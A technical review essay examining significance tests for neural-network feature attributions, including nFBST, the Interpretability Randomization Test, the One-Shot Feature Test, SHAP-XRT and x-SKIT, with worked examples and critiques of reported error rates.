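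The slope of $\cos x_3$ is $-\sin x_3$, which is zero at $x_3 = 0$, and the instance-wise evidence from Grad-nFBST clusters near 1 around that point. This shows that the networks learned where the curve peaks, but not that they estimate the slope there precisely, because a wide posterior centred on zero also gives evidence of 1. With a posterior standard deviation of 0.2, the evidence would exceed 0.05 for all $x_3$ between about −0.4 and 0.4. Doubling the standard deviation would widen that range to about ±0.9, although the true slope is zero at only one point.

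### One hundred features

In the larger simulations, $f_0$ is itself a neural network with random weights and 100 inputs, the last 50 of which have no effect. Dataset 1 has 10,000 observations, and its $f_0$ has three hidden layers of 20 units each, like the network that Liu and colleagues fit. In Dataset 2, the hidden layers of $f_0$ have 16 units each. Dataset 3 has the same $f_0$ as Dataset 2 but only 1,000 observations.

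On the two large data sets, all four versions of nFBST classified every feature correctly, for an F1 score of 1. The best classical test, the t-test, scored 0.91 and 0.89. On the small data set, nFBST scored between 0.82 and 0.85, compared with 0.67 or 0.68 for the classical tests.

These results are good, but the setting is favourable. A network with 20 units per layer can exactly reproduce one with 16 by setting the extra weights to zero, so neither design tests what happens when the fitted network has the wrong form. The features are also independent, and the comparison leaves out Horel and Giesecke's test, the most obvious competitor.

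Liu and colleagues report precision and recall rather than Type I error rates. But with 50 relevant and 50 irrelevant features, we can work backwards to the number of errors on the small data set:

| Test | Relevant features found, out of 50 | Irrelevant features reported, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-nFBST | 42 | 9 |
| DeepLIFT-nFBST | 45 | 11 |
| LRP-nFBST | 43 | 9 |
| LIME-nFBST | 40 | 7 |
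| t-test | 27 | 3 |
| Likelihood ratio test | 27 | 4 |
| Bootstrap | 50 | 48 or 49 |

nFBST classified 14% to 22% of the irrelevant features as significant, compared with 6% for the t-test. Part of the excess may come from a lenient cutoff, since Liu and colleagues give a significance level of 0.05 for the classical tests but no cutoff for nFBST's evidence values.

On the large data sets, nFBST produced no false positives among 100 irrelevant features. A test with a true 5% level would produce none only about 0.6% of the time if its errors were independent. The error rate seems to be far below 5% with 10,000 observations and far above it with 1,000, although these numbers come from only three data sets. Nobody seems to have repeated the simulation over many data sets, as Horel and Giesecke did for their test.

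### Single instances

To evaluate instance-wise results, Liu and colleagues needed a correct label for each feature at each instance. They computed the gradient of $f_0$ and labelled a feature insignificant at an instance if the gradient was below a threshold. They then measured how well each method separated significant from insignificant cases using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen significant case scores higher than a randomly chosen insignificant one.

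Each version of nFBST had a higher average AUC than the plain attribution it builds on at every threshold. LIME did worst, both with and without nFBST. Liu and colleagues attribute this to LIME's inefficient sampling.

The labels favour the gradient because they define significance by the gradient of $f_0$. A large DeepLIFT score for a saturated feature would count as a mistake, even though it answers a reasonable question about the feature.

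The comparison also changes both the score and the networks used to compute it. In the code published by Liu and colleagues, the plain scores come from an ordinary network, while the evidence comes from three pooled Bayesian networks. Averaging over many networks usually makes attributions less noisy, so some of the improvement could come from averaging alone. Ranking instances by the average attribution of the same Bayesian networks would separate the effect of averaging from that of the test.

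AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every evidence value would leave the AUC unchanged but put many more values below 0.05. A high AUC therefore supports ranking instances by their evidence, but not using any particular cutoff.

### Buildings and handwritten digits

The building data set has 768 samples and eight features, and the outcome is the heating load. The feature $x_8$ describes the distribution of glass and takes whole values from 0 to 5, where 0 means the building has no glazing. The evidence for insignificance is more concentrated near 1 at $x_8 = 0$ than at the other values. Liu and colleagues see this as physically correct, because the distribution of glass cannot matter in a building without any.

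However, the slope is hard to interpret here. The values 1 to 5 are codes for where the glass is, such as mostly on the north side or mostly on the east side, so their order is arbitrary and a small increase in $x_8$ has no physical meaning. Going from 0 to 1 also adds windows to the building, which should change the heating load. The data have no values between 0 and 1, so the slope at 0 depends on how the networks interpolate between them.

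For the MNIST digits, Liu and colleagues tested every pixel and compared pictures of the evidence with ordinary attribution maps. Judging by eye, they found that the digits stood out more clearly with nFBST. The exception was Grad-nFBST, which highlighted a messy area until they multiplied the gradient by the input.

That multiplication probably explains much of the improvement, because it automatically assigns evidence of 1 to every pixel whose value is 0, as do LRP and DeepLIFT with a black baseline. The clean background then comes from the scoring rule, not from anything the test learned from the data.

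### Pruning a traffic forecast

*Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks in Traffic Forecasting* applies a version of the test called ST-nFBST to two standard sets of road-sensor data. Its network predicts the speed at each sensor and the size of the noise, which can vary with traffic conditions. On the Los Angeles data, its average error for one-hour forecasts was 3.52, slightly better than the best competing method's 3.56. This result reflects the quality of the Bayesian forecasting network, not the accuracy of the significance tests.

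The tests served mainly to choose inputs. A sensor's own readings from the last 30 minutes were generally significant, while older readings often were not. The researchers then removed some of the inputs, retrained the network, and compared the errors for a central sensor with many neighbours and a marginal one with few:

| Sensor | Forecast | All inputs | Without the sensor's last 15 minutes | Without insignificant sensors |
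|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (central) | 15 minutes | 1.97 | 2.18 | 1.91 |
| 0 (central) | 1 hour | 2.97 | 2.87 | 2.47 |
| 181 (marginal) | 15 minutes | 2.68 | 3.32 | 1.70 |
| 181 (marginal) | 1 hour | 3.77 | 3.76 | 1.71 |

Recent readings clearly help with short forecasts but make little difference to forecasts an hour ahead. Removing the insignificant sensors reduced the forecast error in every case, sometimes by more than half.

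The size of that reduction is a little suspicious. Before pruning, the error at sensor 181 grew from 2.68 to 3.77 as the forecast got longer, but after pruning it hardly grew. The comparison also lacks a control that removes the same number of sensors at random, so some of the benefit could come from having fewer inputs. Nobody knows the true significance of each sensor, so the experiment can show that the tests are useful for pruning but cannot measure their error rate.

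### How the evidence behaves when a feature has no effect

Liu and colleagues state that, under certain constraints, the evidence for an insignificant feature converges to 1 as the sample grows, citing a proof in their appendix. This would make high values easy to interpret, but the claim conflicts with the standard large-sample theory of the test.

The conflict is easy to see for a single attribution with a Gaussian posterior, where $Ev(H_0) = 2\Phi(-|m|/s)$. If the true attribution is zero and the posterior is well calibrated, the posterior mean $m$ varies across data sets around zero with standard deviation $s$. The ratio $Z = m/s$ then has a standard normal distribution, so

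$$\Pr\bigl(Ev(H_0) \le c\bigr) = \Pr\bigl(2\Phi(-|Z|) \le c\bigr) = c .$$

The evidence is therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. More data make $m$ and $s$ smaller at the same rate, so their ratio doesn't converge to a fixed value and the evidence doesn't approach 1. At any large sample size, the evidence falls below 0.05 in 5% of data sets, as a p-value does.

The inventors of the test prove a more general result. Pereira and Stern (2020), in *The e-value*, consider a model with $t$ parameters and a null hypothesis that leaves $h$ of them free. If the null hypothesis is true, the evidence against it, $1 - Ev(H_0)$, satisfies approximately

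$$\Pr\bigl(1 - Ev(H_0) \le c\bigr) = Q\bigl(t - h,\; Q^{-1}(t, c)\bigr),$$

where $Q(k, \cdot)$ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. For a single attribution, $t = 1$ and $h = 0$, so the right-hand side is just $c$ and the distribution is again uniform.

Stern, Pereira and colleagues explain in *The e-value and the Full Bayesian Significance Test* (2022) when the evidence does converge to 1. The null hypothesis must cover a range with positive width, and the true value must lie inside that range. "The slope is between −0.1 and 0.1" covers such a range, unlike "the slope is zero". An analyst who wants to show that a feature is unimportant could therefore test a range of negligible slopes instead of exactly zero.

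Liu and colleagues' claim could still hold for some approximate posteriors. Variational training penalises weights that differ from the prior, so it may return an irrelevant feature's weights almost to the prior, with means near zero and a large spread. The ratio $m/s$ would then be close to zero and the evidence close to 1, which would also explain the lack of false positives on the large data sets. But the high evidence would come from the prior and the approximation, and the large spread would also make weak effects such as $x_6$ hard to detect.

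In the eight-feature simulation, the values for $x_7$ were about 0.62 to 0.64, much closer to the uniform distribution's median of 0.5 than to 1. A cutoff of 0.3 would have separated $x_7$ from $x_6$, but if the evidence for irrelevant features is uniformly distributed, 30% of them would also count as significant at that cutoff.

Statisticians disagree about whether the evidence value measures evidence. Ly and Wagenmakers point out that a researcher who keeps collecting data and checks the evidence value repeatedly will eventually see it fall below 0.05, even if the null hypothesis is true. Kelter replies that their objections depend on an assumption that Bayes factors need but this test was designed to avoid. In their rejoinder, *Measure-theoretic musings cannot salvage the Full Bayesian Significance Test*, Ly and Wagenmakers (2022) accept that the test may measure surprise under a single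 model but insist that evidence requires comparing the predictions of two hypotheses.

The dispute matters less than it may seem for interpreting neural networks, because supporters of the test also warn against reading high evidence values as confirmation. *fbst* (2020), which introduces an R package for the test, states that the evidence value cannot confirm a null hypothesis.

### What a diagonal posterior gets wrong

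The uniform distribution requires a posterior with the right width, but the diagonal Gaussian in nFBST can make the spread of an attribution too small or too large.

A linear model with two features shows both errors. Suppose floor area and number of rooms have equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, and only floor area affects the price. In the exact posterior with a flat prior, the two slopes have a correlation of −0.9. The best diagonal approximation keeps the correct means but shrinks each standard deviation to $\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 0.44$ of its true value. The number of rooms would then be significant at the 5% level in about 39% of data sets.

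The sum of the two slopes gives the effect of increasing both features together. The data determine this sum quite precisely, but the approximation errs in the opposite direction here, overstating the sum's standard deviation by about 38%. As a result, the Type I error rate drops to about 0.7% and the test loses power.

The diagonal approximation gives each slope the spread it would have if the features were uncorrelated, much as shuffling does in Mandel and Barnett's permutation test. Liu and colleagues simulated only independent features, so their simulations would not reveal this problem.

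Liu and colleagues suggest judging the approximation by its prediction error. That wouldn't work in this example, because the exact and approximate posteriors have the same means and therefore the same average predictions. The posteriors differ only in width, which affects the evidence.

Pooling three Bayesian networks adds some of the missing variation, but three runs are very few for estimating a spread. If attributions are normally distributed across runs, the standard deviation estimated from three runs can easily be anywhere from 0.16 to 1.9 times the true value.

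It isn't clear that the networks in the ensemble should be Bayesian. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) compared ensembles of ordinary networks with ensembles of Bayesian ones. Once the ensembles were large enough, the ordinary networks consistently did better on data like the training data, though the Bayesian ones did better on unfamiliar data. These results concern predictions, and the ranking could differ for attributions.

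### Why the slope at one point is hard to estimate

Even an exact posterior may be unreliable for a single instance, because a function's slope at a point is harder to estimate than its height. We can estimate the height by averaging nearby outcomes, but estimating the slope requires differences between those outcomes, which are small compared with the noise.

For a general function of eight features with two bounded derivatives, the best possible error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/6}$ for the function's height and $n^{-1/12}$ for its slope. Halving the error therefore takes 64 times as much data for the height and 4,096 times as much for the slope. Neural networks can do much better if $f_0$ has a simple structure, but an analyst usually doesn't know whether it does.

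Another problem is that a fitted network may smooth out corners in the true function. For example, the slope of $f_0(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is 0 at $x = -0.1$, but a network that rounds off the corner may have a positive slope there. If all the sampled networks round it off in a similar way, their slopes will have similar errors. The posterior spread doesn't measure this shared error, so the evidence for a zero slope will be low even though the true slope is zero.

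Averages over the population are easier to estimate. Jeremiah Zhe Liu proves that a Bayesian network learns the mean squared slope at least as fast as it learns the function. His theorem on the coverage of credible intervals also concerns this average and assumes the exact posterior, so it doesn't justify the evidence for one instance under a diagonal approximation.

### Many plausible networks and one deployed network

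An nFBST result describes a distribution of networks, whereas a bank or a hospital usually runs only one. Suppose the slope for an applicant's age has a posterior mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The evidence for a zero slope is 0.62, so age is not significant. But the bank's own network could easily have a slope of 0.4 and respond strongly to age. The test shows only that the effect of age in $f_0$ is uncertain given the data.

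Conversely, a feature can be significant at an instance where the deployed network is flat, if nearly all plausible networks have a positive slope there. To find out how the deployed network responds, we can compute its gradient directly.

Chen and colleagues' Laplace method stays closer to the deployed network because it centres the distribution on that network's weights. They distinguish the distribution of explanations under an approximate posterior from the ideal one under the exact posterior. Sampling more networks improves the estimate of the approximate distribution but doesn't bring that distribution closer to the ideal one.

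### Recent checks on attribution uncertainty

*A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tests whether bands of attributions have the expected coverage, meaning the share of new attributions that fall inside them. For an ensemble of five networks, it builds a band from the lowest and highest attributions of four and checks whether the fifth network's attribution falls inside. If the five networks are interchangeable, the fifth has a 2/5 chance of giving the lowest or highest attribution, so the expected coverage is 0.6. The measured coverage was 0.601.

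For Monte Carlo dropout, which creates different networks by switching off random units, the study used 20 draws per instance to build a band and another 20 to check it. At a nominal level of 50%, expected and measured coverage were both 0.455. For the Laplace approximation, measured coverage was 0.014 to 0.024 below expected coverage.

This is a useful check of the software and the number of draws, but a method can pass it even if its posterior is badly wrong. The diagonal approximation in the house-price example would pass, because new draws from it have the same narrow spread as the old ones. The study notes that it doesn't compare the bands with a true posterior distribution of explanations.

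*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) evaluates other recent methods for measuring attribution uncertainty, which report the variance of each feature's attribution across dropout networks. That variance corresponds to $s^2$ in the Gaussian formula, so it has the same problem if the sampled networks vary too little.

*Explainable Bayesian deep learning through input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) uses networks in which each weight has an on/off switch, and computes credible intervals for local explanation coefficients. Switches suit significance testing because they can make a feature's effect exactly zero, which a continuous Gaussian posterior cannot do. However, the intervals come from sampling the weights with one pattern of switches held fixed, so they omit uncertainty about which connections belong in the network.

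There seem to be no independent replications of nFBST. The traffic study comes from the same four researchers, and *Nonparametric FBST for Validating Linear Models* (2024) cites nFBST but addresses a different problem. A basic calibration study would be feasible, at least for the eight-feature function. It could fit three Bayesian networks to each of 500 simulated data sets, for a total of 1,500, which is about as many as Mandel and Barnett's permutation test requires for three features. The share of data sets in which the evidence for $x_7$ falls below 0.05 would estimate the Type I error rate.

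## Testing one prediction by replacing features

A bank that has to justify refusing a loan needs a claim about the network it runs and the applicant it refused. nFBST can test a single input, but its result concerns $f_0$ rather than the network. Replacement tests examine a particular network's prediction for a particular input. They replace one feature's value with random draws, keep the rest of the input fixed, and compare the new predictions with the original one.

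### A null hypothesis that is always false

Sawaya's mirror statistics and knockoffs both count a feature as irrelevant if the outcome is independent of it given all the other features:

$$H_0: \; Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j} ,$$

where $X_{-j}$ stands for every feature except $j$.

An analyst could turn this into a hypothesis about a network by replacing the recorded outcome $Y$ with the prediction $\hat Y = f(X)$. Burns and colleagues argue that this cannot work, because a dense network's output changes at least slightly whenever any input changes. Recorded prices contain noise, so houses that differ only in number of rooms can have the same distribution of prices, but they almost never have exactly the same prediction. A test with enough power would therefore report every feature as significant.

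Flat regions in a function don't make the null hypothesis true. Small changes in $b$ have no effect on $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b)$ where $2a - b$ is negative, but conditional independence requires that $b$ have no effect on the output almost everywhere in the population.

One way to avoid the problem is to test prediction errors instead of predictions. *AICO* (2025) masks a feature in a fixed model and counts how many observations in a test set get a larger error. If masking the number of rooms increases the error for 60 of 100 houses, a one-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.028. The randomness comes from the sample of houses, so the result describes the model's behaviour over a population, not its prediction for one house.

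### The Interpretability Randomization Test

Burns and colleagues instead call a feature important if the prediction is surprising compared with the predictions that uninformative replacements would give. Let $S$ be the set of features to test, such as one column of a table or a patch of pixels. Let $Q$ be the replacement distribution, and let $T$ be a test statistic, for example the output itself. The null hypothesis is

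$$H_0: \; T(f(x)) \preceq T(f(\tilde x)), \qquad \tilde x = (\tilde x_S, x_{-S}), \quad \tilde x_S \sim Q(\,\cdot \mid x_{-S}) .$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that, for every threshold, the left side is no more likely than the right side to exceed it. The left side must therefore have a distribution, which requires treating the observed input as a random draw, although the analyst has only one. In practice the test uses the boundary case, in which both sides have the same distribution, because it is the hardest to reject.

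The Interpretability Randomization Test (IRT) has five steps:

1. Run the network on the input and compute $t = T(f(x))$.
2. Draw a replacement for $x_S$ from $Q$, keep all other features, run the network again, and compute $\tilde t$.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are $K$ replacement statistics.
4. Compute the p-value, $\hat p = \bigl(1 + \#\{\tilde t \ge t\}\bigr) / (K + 1)$.
5. Do the same for every other feature or patch, and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

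Suppose a network predicts a price of 420,000 for a house, and we replace the size of its garden 99 times. If three of the new predictions are 420,000 or more, the p-value is $(1 + 3)/100 = 0.04$. Adding one to both counts, as in permutation tests, keeps the p-value valid for any number of replacements $K$.

With $K$ draws, the p-value can't fall below $1/(K+1)$, which matters when there are many features. With 100 features, 100 draws and a target FDR of 0.2, Benjamini-Hochberg selects a feature with the smallest possible p-value, $1/101$, only if it selects at least five features in total.

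### The One-Shot Feature Test

If the replacements come from a large generative model, drawing thousands of them per feature takes too long. The One-Shot Feature Test (OSFT) uses a single replacement per feature and computes the difference $z_i = T(f(x)) - T(f(\tilde x^{(i)}))$. It then borrows the threshold from knockoffs and finds the smallest $z^*$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{z_i \le -z^*\}}{\#\{z_i \ge z^*\}} \le \alpha .$$

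Suppose eight patches have differences of 9.1, 6.3, 4.0, 2.2, 1.5, 0.4, −0.3 and −0.6, and the target is 0.2. At a cutoff of 1.5, five patches are at or above the cutoff and none are at or below −1.5, so the ratio is $1/5$ and all five count as important. At a cutoff of 0.4, the ratio rises to $2/6$, which exceeds the target. With this target, the OSFT reports either no features or at least five.

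The basic version detects only features that raise the output. A two-sided version draws a second replacement for each feature and measures squared distances from the prediction made with that replacement.

Burns and colleagues prove that the OSFT controls the FDR if the differences are independent. This is a strong condition for a single input, because every difference contains the same $f(x)$. It holds if the features are independent and the function is a sum of one term per feature, since $z_i$ then depends only on feature $i$. For features pooled from several independent inputs, they prove that the FDR is at most $N\alpha$, where $N$ is the largest number of features tested in any one input.

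### Error rates on simulated inputs

In the simulation, each feature value has a 70% chance of coming from the replacement distribution, a standard normal, and a 30% chance of coming from a normal distribution centred on 4. Values from the second distribution are called "interesting". In a correlated version, earlier features shift the mean of the replacement distribution.

The table compares the IRT and the OSFT on two models. One is a neural network trained to predict the sum of the absolute values of 25 features. The other has 100 features in 50 pairs, and its output rises only when both members of a pair have absolute values of at least 3. Each cell shows the FDR followed by the power, for one-sided tests with a target FDR of 0.2.

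| Model | Features | IRT | OSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | independent | 0.139 / 0.979 | 0.212 / 0.962 |
| Neural network | correlated | 0.129 / 0.716 | 0.142 / 0.611 |
| Paired thresholds | independent | 0.002 / 0.393 | 0.006 / 0.836 |
| Paired thresholds | correlated | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.073 / 0.025 |

Only one FDR, 0.212, exceeds the target of 0.2. If the tests are independent, Benjamini-Hochberg holds the FDR at the target times the share of irrelevant features, $0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.14$, and the IRT's FDR is almost exactly that, at 0.139.

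The IRT's power in the third row, 0.393, is probably low because it uses only 100 draws. An average input has only about six detectable features, and at least five have to reach the smallest possible p-value before the procedure reports any, so more draws would increase the power. The OSFT's power of 0.836 is close to the maximum here, because a value centred on 4 exceeds 3 only 84% of the time.

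Burns and colleagues also compared the tests with six attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and DeepLIFT. Even when they gave those methods the best possible cutoff in hindsight, the tests had higher power at relevant FDR levels in every setting except the network with independent features, where the best attribution methods did about as well.

### Image patches and movie reviews

The OSFT's main application was to Inception v3, an image classifier. A generative inpainting model replaced rectangular patches with plausible background, and the test statistic was the classifier's score for the predicted class. At a target FDR of 0.2 on 50 images, the test selected 72 of 222 patches that Burns and colleagues had drawn by hand. It also selected 50 of 169 patches that came from an object detector and random placement.

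In one photograph of two impalas, LIME selected the left one and the OSFT selected the right one. Replacing the left impala barely changed the predicted probability of "impala", but replacing the right one reduced it a lot. Anyone can check this result by looking at the filled-in images, which is an advantage over a heatmap.

The same check exposes mistakes. In a picture of an airship, the classifier gave the correct class a probability of 0.970. Inpainting over the airship lowered it to 0.052. But the test also selected a patch of sky, because the inpainting model had filled it with something unrealistic and the probability fell to 0.811. The classifier responded to what the inpainting model had added, not to the loss of the sky. Burns and colleagues traced many of the counterintuitive selections to poor replacements of this kind.

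They also shifted the automatic patches diagonally by one pixel in each of four directions and repeated the test. On average, 74.9% of the patches selected in at least one of two runs were selected in both. If each run selects 50 patches, about seven of them are not selected in the other run, which is a large change for a one-pixel shift.

For text, they tested 95,518 words from 1,000 movie reviews at a target FDR of 0.15. The classifier was a version of the language model BERT, and a second BERT model supplied the replacement words. The test selected about 4% of the words, including "terrible", "disappointed" and "wonderful".

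These selections look sensible, but the proven limit on false discoveries is too high to guarantee anything in either application. With 222 hand-drawn patches in 50 images, at least one image has five or more patches, so $N\alpha$ is at least $5 \times 0.2 = 1$. The reviews average 96 words each, which puts the limit above 14. The evidence for error control on real data therefore comes from the simulations, where the replacement distribution was exactly correct.

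### A surprising value is not always an important feature

In the simulated network, all 25 features affect the output in the same way, and the correct answer for each feature depends only on whether its value came from the replacement distribution. The test can therefore distinguish unusual values from ordinary ones without distinguishing features the network relies on heavily from those it barely uses.

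Suppose a network adds $w$ times the floor area to its price prediction. For any positive $w$, replacing the floor area raises the prediction exactly when the new value is larger, so the IRT's p-value is the same whether $w$ is 3,000 per square metre or 0.000001. The IRT therefore still has part of the problem that led Burns and colleagues to reject conditional independence, because an effect in the ninth decimal place can be significant if the feature's value is extreme. The OSFT is less prone to this problem because it applies one cutoff to the sizes of all the differences. An analyst who uses the IRT should report how much the prediction changed as well as the p-value.

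The p-value also depends heavily on $Q$. For example, a house with a floor area of 200 square metres has a p-value of about 0.02 if replacements come from all houses, whose floor areas have a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 40. The p-value is about 0.31 if replacements come only from houses with the same number of rooms and the same plot size, whose floor areas have a mean of 190 and a standard deviation of 20. Both p-values are correct, because the house is unusually large among all houses but not among similar ones.

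If the replacements are drawn from the exact distribution of the feature given all the others, the observed value comes from the same distribution as they do, so the original prediction is equally likely to take any rank among the new ones. Over many houses, floor area would then be significant at the 5% level in at most 5% of them, and so would an irrelevant feature such as the colour of the door.

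The IRT can find important features more often than that only if $Q$ differs from the true conditional distribution. In the simulation, $Q$ leaves out the interesting values, and inpainting usually leaves out the object. The effect is harder to control with movie reviews, because if a review also mentions "bad acting", another negative word is likely to replace "terrible". A better language model could therefore make "terrible" look less important.

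### The conditional randomization test

The IRT also keeps every other feature at its observed value, so it can miss important features that are redundant. If either of two impalas is enough for the classifier, replacing one barely changes the prediction, and neither is significant. *SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by testing a feature in many contexts, each keeping a different subset of the other features. It builds on the conditional randomization test (CRT), which Candès and colleagues introduced in 2018.

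The CRT tests whether the recorded outcome is independent of feature $j$ given the other features. The analyst computes a statistic on the whole data set, redraws the column for feature $j$ from its distribution given the other columns, and recomputes the statistic. After $K$ redraws, the p-value has the same form as the IRT's. Under the null hypothesis, the real column is another draw from the same distribution, so its statistic has the same distribution as the recomputed ones.

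Like knockoffs, the redrawn columns keep their correlations with the other features. *CRT* (2026) notes that the test controls Type I error exactly for any test statistic if the true conditional distribution is known. The CRT assumes nothing about how the outcome depends on the features, so it suits problems with many unlabelled observations and few labelled ones.

### SHAP-XRT for one feature and one subset

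SHAP-XRT moves this idea from a data set to one input $x$ and a fixed network $f$ with outputs between 0 and 1, such as a predicted probability. For a subset $C$ of the features, let $\tilde X_C$ be a random input that keeps the observed values in $C$ and draws all the others from their distribution given those values. The null hypothesis for feature $j$ and subset $C$ is that revealing $x_j$ doesn't change the distribution of the output:

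$$H_{0,j,C}: \; f(\tilde X_{C \cup \{j\}}) \overset{d}{=} f(\tilde X_C) .$$

For a patient, $j$ could be age and $C$ could be blood pressure and weight. The test works as follows:

1. Draw $L$ inputs that keep the features in $C$ and feature $j$. Run the network on them and summarise the outputs in one number $t$, such as their mean.
2. Draw $L$ inputs that keep only the features in $C$, and compute the same summary $\tilde t$.
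3. Repeat step 2 until there are $K$ values of $\tilde t$.
4. Compute $\hat p = \bigl(1 + \#\{\tilde t \ge t\}\bigr)/(K+1)$.

Teneggi and colleagues prove that this p-value is valid for any summary. Under the null hypothesis, $t$ and the $K$ values of $\tilde t$ are independent draws from the same distribution, so $t$ is equally likely to have any rank among them. If $C$ contains every feature except $j$, step 1 has nothing left to draw and always returns $f(x)$. The procedure is then the IRT with the true conditional distribution as $Q$.

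For smaller subsets, the null hypothesis concerns two distributions that the analyst can sample without limit, and the number of draws strongly affects the result. Suppose the outputs are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that revealing age raises their mean from 0.5 to 0.6. With $L = 1$ and many null draws, the test rejects at the 5% level in only about 26% of runs, so two analysts testing the same patient and network could easily reach different verdicts. With $L = 25$ and the mean as the summary, the test rejects in more than 99.9% of runs.

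Teneggi and colleagues show that, for the mean, the p-value approaches $1/(K+1)$ as $L$ grows if revealing the feature raises the average output at all, and 1 otherwise. An increase of 0.000001 would then be as significant as an increase of 0.5. No data set limits the sample size here, so given enough computing time, the p-value shows only the sign of the effect.

### How large a Shapley value has to be

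The Shapley value $\phi_j$ is a weighted average of the contributions $\gamma_{j,C}$, each of which is the expected change in output when feature $j$ is added to subset $C$. Each contribution has its own SHAP-XRT test, and Teneggi and colleagues show that the contribution bounds the test's expected p-value.

The derivation uses $L = 1$ and the output itself as the statistic. Let $\Gamma$ be the difference between one random output with feature $j$ revealed and one without it, so that its mean is $\gamma_{j,C}$. The expected p-value is

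$$\mathrm{E}[\hat p_{j,C}] = \frac{1 + K \Pr(\Gamma \le 0)}{K + 1} .$$

The outputs lie between 0 and 1, so $1 - \Gamma$ is never negative. Markov's inequality then gives $\Pr(\Gamma \le 0) = \Pr(1 - \Gamma \ge 1) \le 1 - \gamma_{j,C}$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{E}[\hat p_{j,C}] \le 1 - \frac{K}{K+1}\,\gamma_{j,C} .$$

For negative contributions, the expected p-value also has a lower bound, which approaches $\gamma_{j,C}^2$ as $K$ grows. At the 5% level with many draws, a contribution above 0.95 guarantees an expected p-value below 0.05, and a contribution below about −0.22 guarantees one above 0.05. A contribution between these values doesn't determine whether the expected p-value is above or below 0.05. The upper bound is also loose. In the age example, the contribution is 0.1, so the upper bound is 0.9, but the expected p-value is about 0.24.

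To test the feature as a whole, Teneggi and colleagues average the p-values over all subsets with the Shapley weights and double the result, which gives a valid p-value however the individual tests depend on one another. Its expected value satisfies

$$\mathrm{E}[\hat p_j] \le 2\left(1 - \frac{K}{K+1}\,\phi_j\right) .$$

This bound falls to 0.05 only when the Shapley value reaches about 0.975, or slightly more with few draws. Even then, the bound applies to the average p-value, not to the probability of rejection.

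Few features have Shapley values that high. Teneggi and colleagues give the example of a patient whose age, blood pressure, weight and height have Shapley values of 0.30, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.20. Weight has the largest value, but its bound of 1.3 doesn't restrict the p-value, which can't exceed 1. Any Shapley value of 0.5 or less gives a bound of at least 1.

The combined null hypothesis, which they call "global", covers all subsets of the other features for one input, not a population of inputs. Rejecting it means revealing this patient's weight changes the distribution of the output for at least one of these subsets.

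### Three experiments with SHAP-XRT

In the simplest experiment, the network is a known function of six features. Teneggi and colleagues computed contributions and p-values for 1,000 inputs. The experiment illustrates the theorem's upper and lower bounds but does not test its usefulness.

Another experiment uses artificial images made of four patches, each of which may contain a noisy cross. The correct label is positive if there is at least one cross. Teneggi and colleagues trained a convolutional and a fully connected network and estimated how often a patch's contribution exceeds 0.95 when it has a cross and the kept patches have none. They varied the amount of training data and the noise in the test images. If a badly trained network overlooks a cross, a small contribution describes that network correctly, but it still counts as a loss of power because the patch contains a cross.

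One experiment uses 1,425 microscope images of blood, in which a network detects a stage of the malaria parasite with more than 99% validation accuracy. Each quadrant of an image is one feature, so each has eight subsets of the other three quadrants to test. In one image, a single quadrant contains an infected cell. That quadrant's Shapley value is close to 1, and all eight of its p-values are close to 0.

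In another image, two quadrants contain infected cells, and each has a Shapley value of about 0.5. For either quadrant, the test rejects in the four contexts where the other infected quadrant is hidden. In the remaining four, the other infected quadrant is already visible, so revealing a second one adds nothing. The IRT tests only the context where everything else is visible, so it would miss both quadrants.

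The Shapley bound for each quadrant is $2(1 - 0.5) = 1$, so it can't reject the combined hypothesis, even though the hypothesis is false. Doubling the average p-value doesn't reject it either, because half the p-values are near 0 and half are near 1. A Bonferroni correction over the eight tests would reject it with 159 or more null draws. *MinShap* (2026), which studies ways of combining such p-values at the population level, notes that Bonferroni is valid under any dependence, while Fisher's and Stouffer's methods require independent tests.

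The blood experiment also departs from the theory by masking quadrants with a fixed average of the training images instead of drawing replacements. With a fixed mask, all $K$ null outputs are the same number, so the algorithm can return only two p-values, $1/(K+1)$ and 1. Comparing the original and masked outputs directly would be just as informative.

### Significant features that the network ignores

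SHAP-XRT can also find a feature significant when the network doesn't use it. Suppose a network computes a price from floor area alone, and $C$ is empty. Revealing that a house has eight rooms makes a large floor area more likely, so the distribution of predictions shifts upwards. The null hypothesis for the number of rooms is false, although changing that number never changes the network's output. This doesn't happen when $C$ contains floor area.

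*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) tests concepts that people can name, such as "stripes" or "orange bill", instead of pixels. Its test for a single input, x-SKIT, compares the model's outputs on two sets of random draws, one of which shares one more concept with the input than the other does.

In one experiment, a network counts coloured digits in an image with more than 99% accuracy. The number of red threes depends on the numbers of orange threes and green fives, but green fives have no influence if there are no orange threes. For the predicted number of red threes, x-SKIT found the green fives important in images with orange threes and controlled the Type I error in images without orange threes. Grad-CAM, a gradient method for images, highlighted only the red threes.

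Teneggi and Sulam consider the map potentially misleading because it would not show a user that the prediction depends on green fives. But a network that counts red threes almost perfectly would gain little from using green fives. The test draws whole new images with a given number of green fives, and the number of red threes in them varies accordingly. Its result correctly describes how predictions and concepts are associated in the data, but the map is probably better for finding out which digits the network uses.

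### Betting against the null hypothesis

x-SKIT also changes how long a test runs. Instead of fixing the number of draws, Teneggi and Sulam start with a wealth of 1 and bet against the null hypothesis at each draw:

$$W_t = W_{t-1}(1 + v_t \kappa_t) .$$

Here $v_t$ is the stake and $\kappa_t$ is the payoff, both between −1 and 1. The payoff averages zero if revealing the concept makes no difference. The test rejects as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 at the 5% level. Under the null hypothesis, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, so the analyst can stop at any time. If every bet increased the wealth by 20%, the test would reject after 17 draws.

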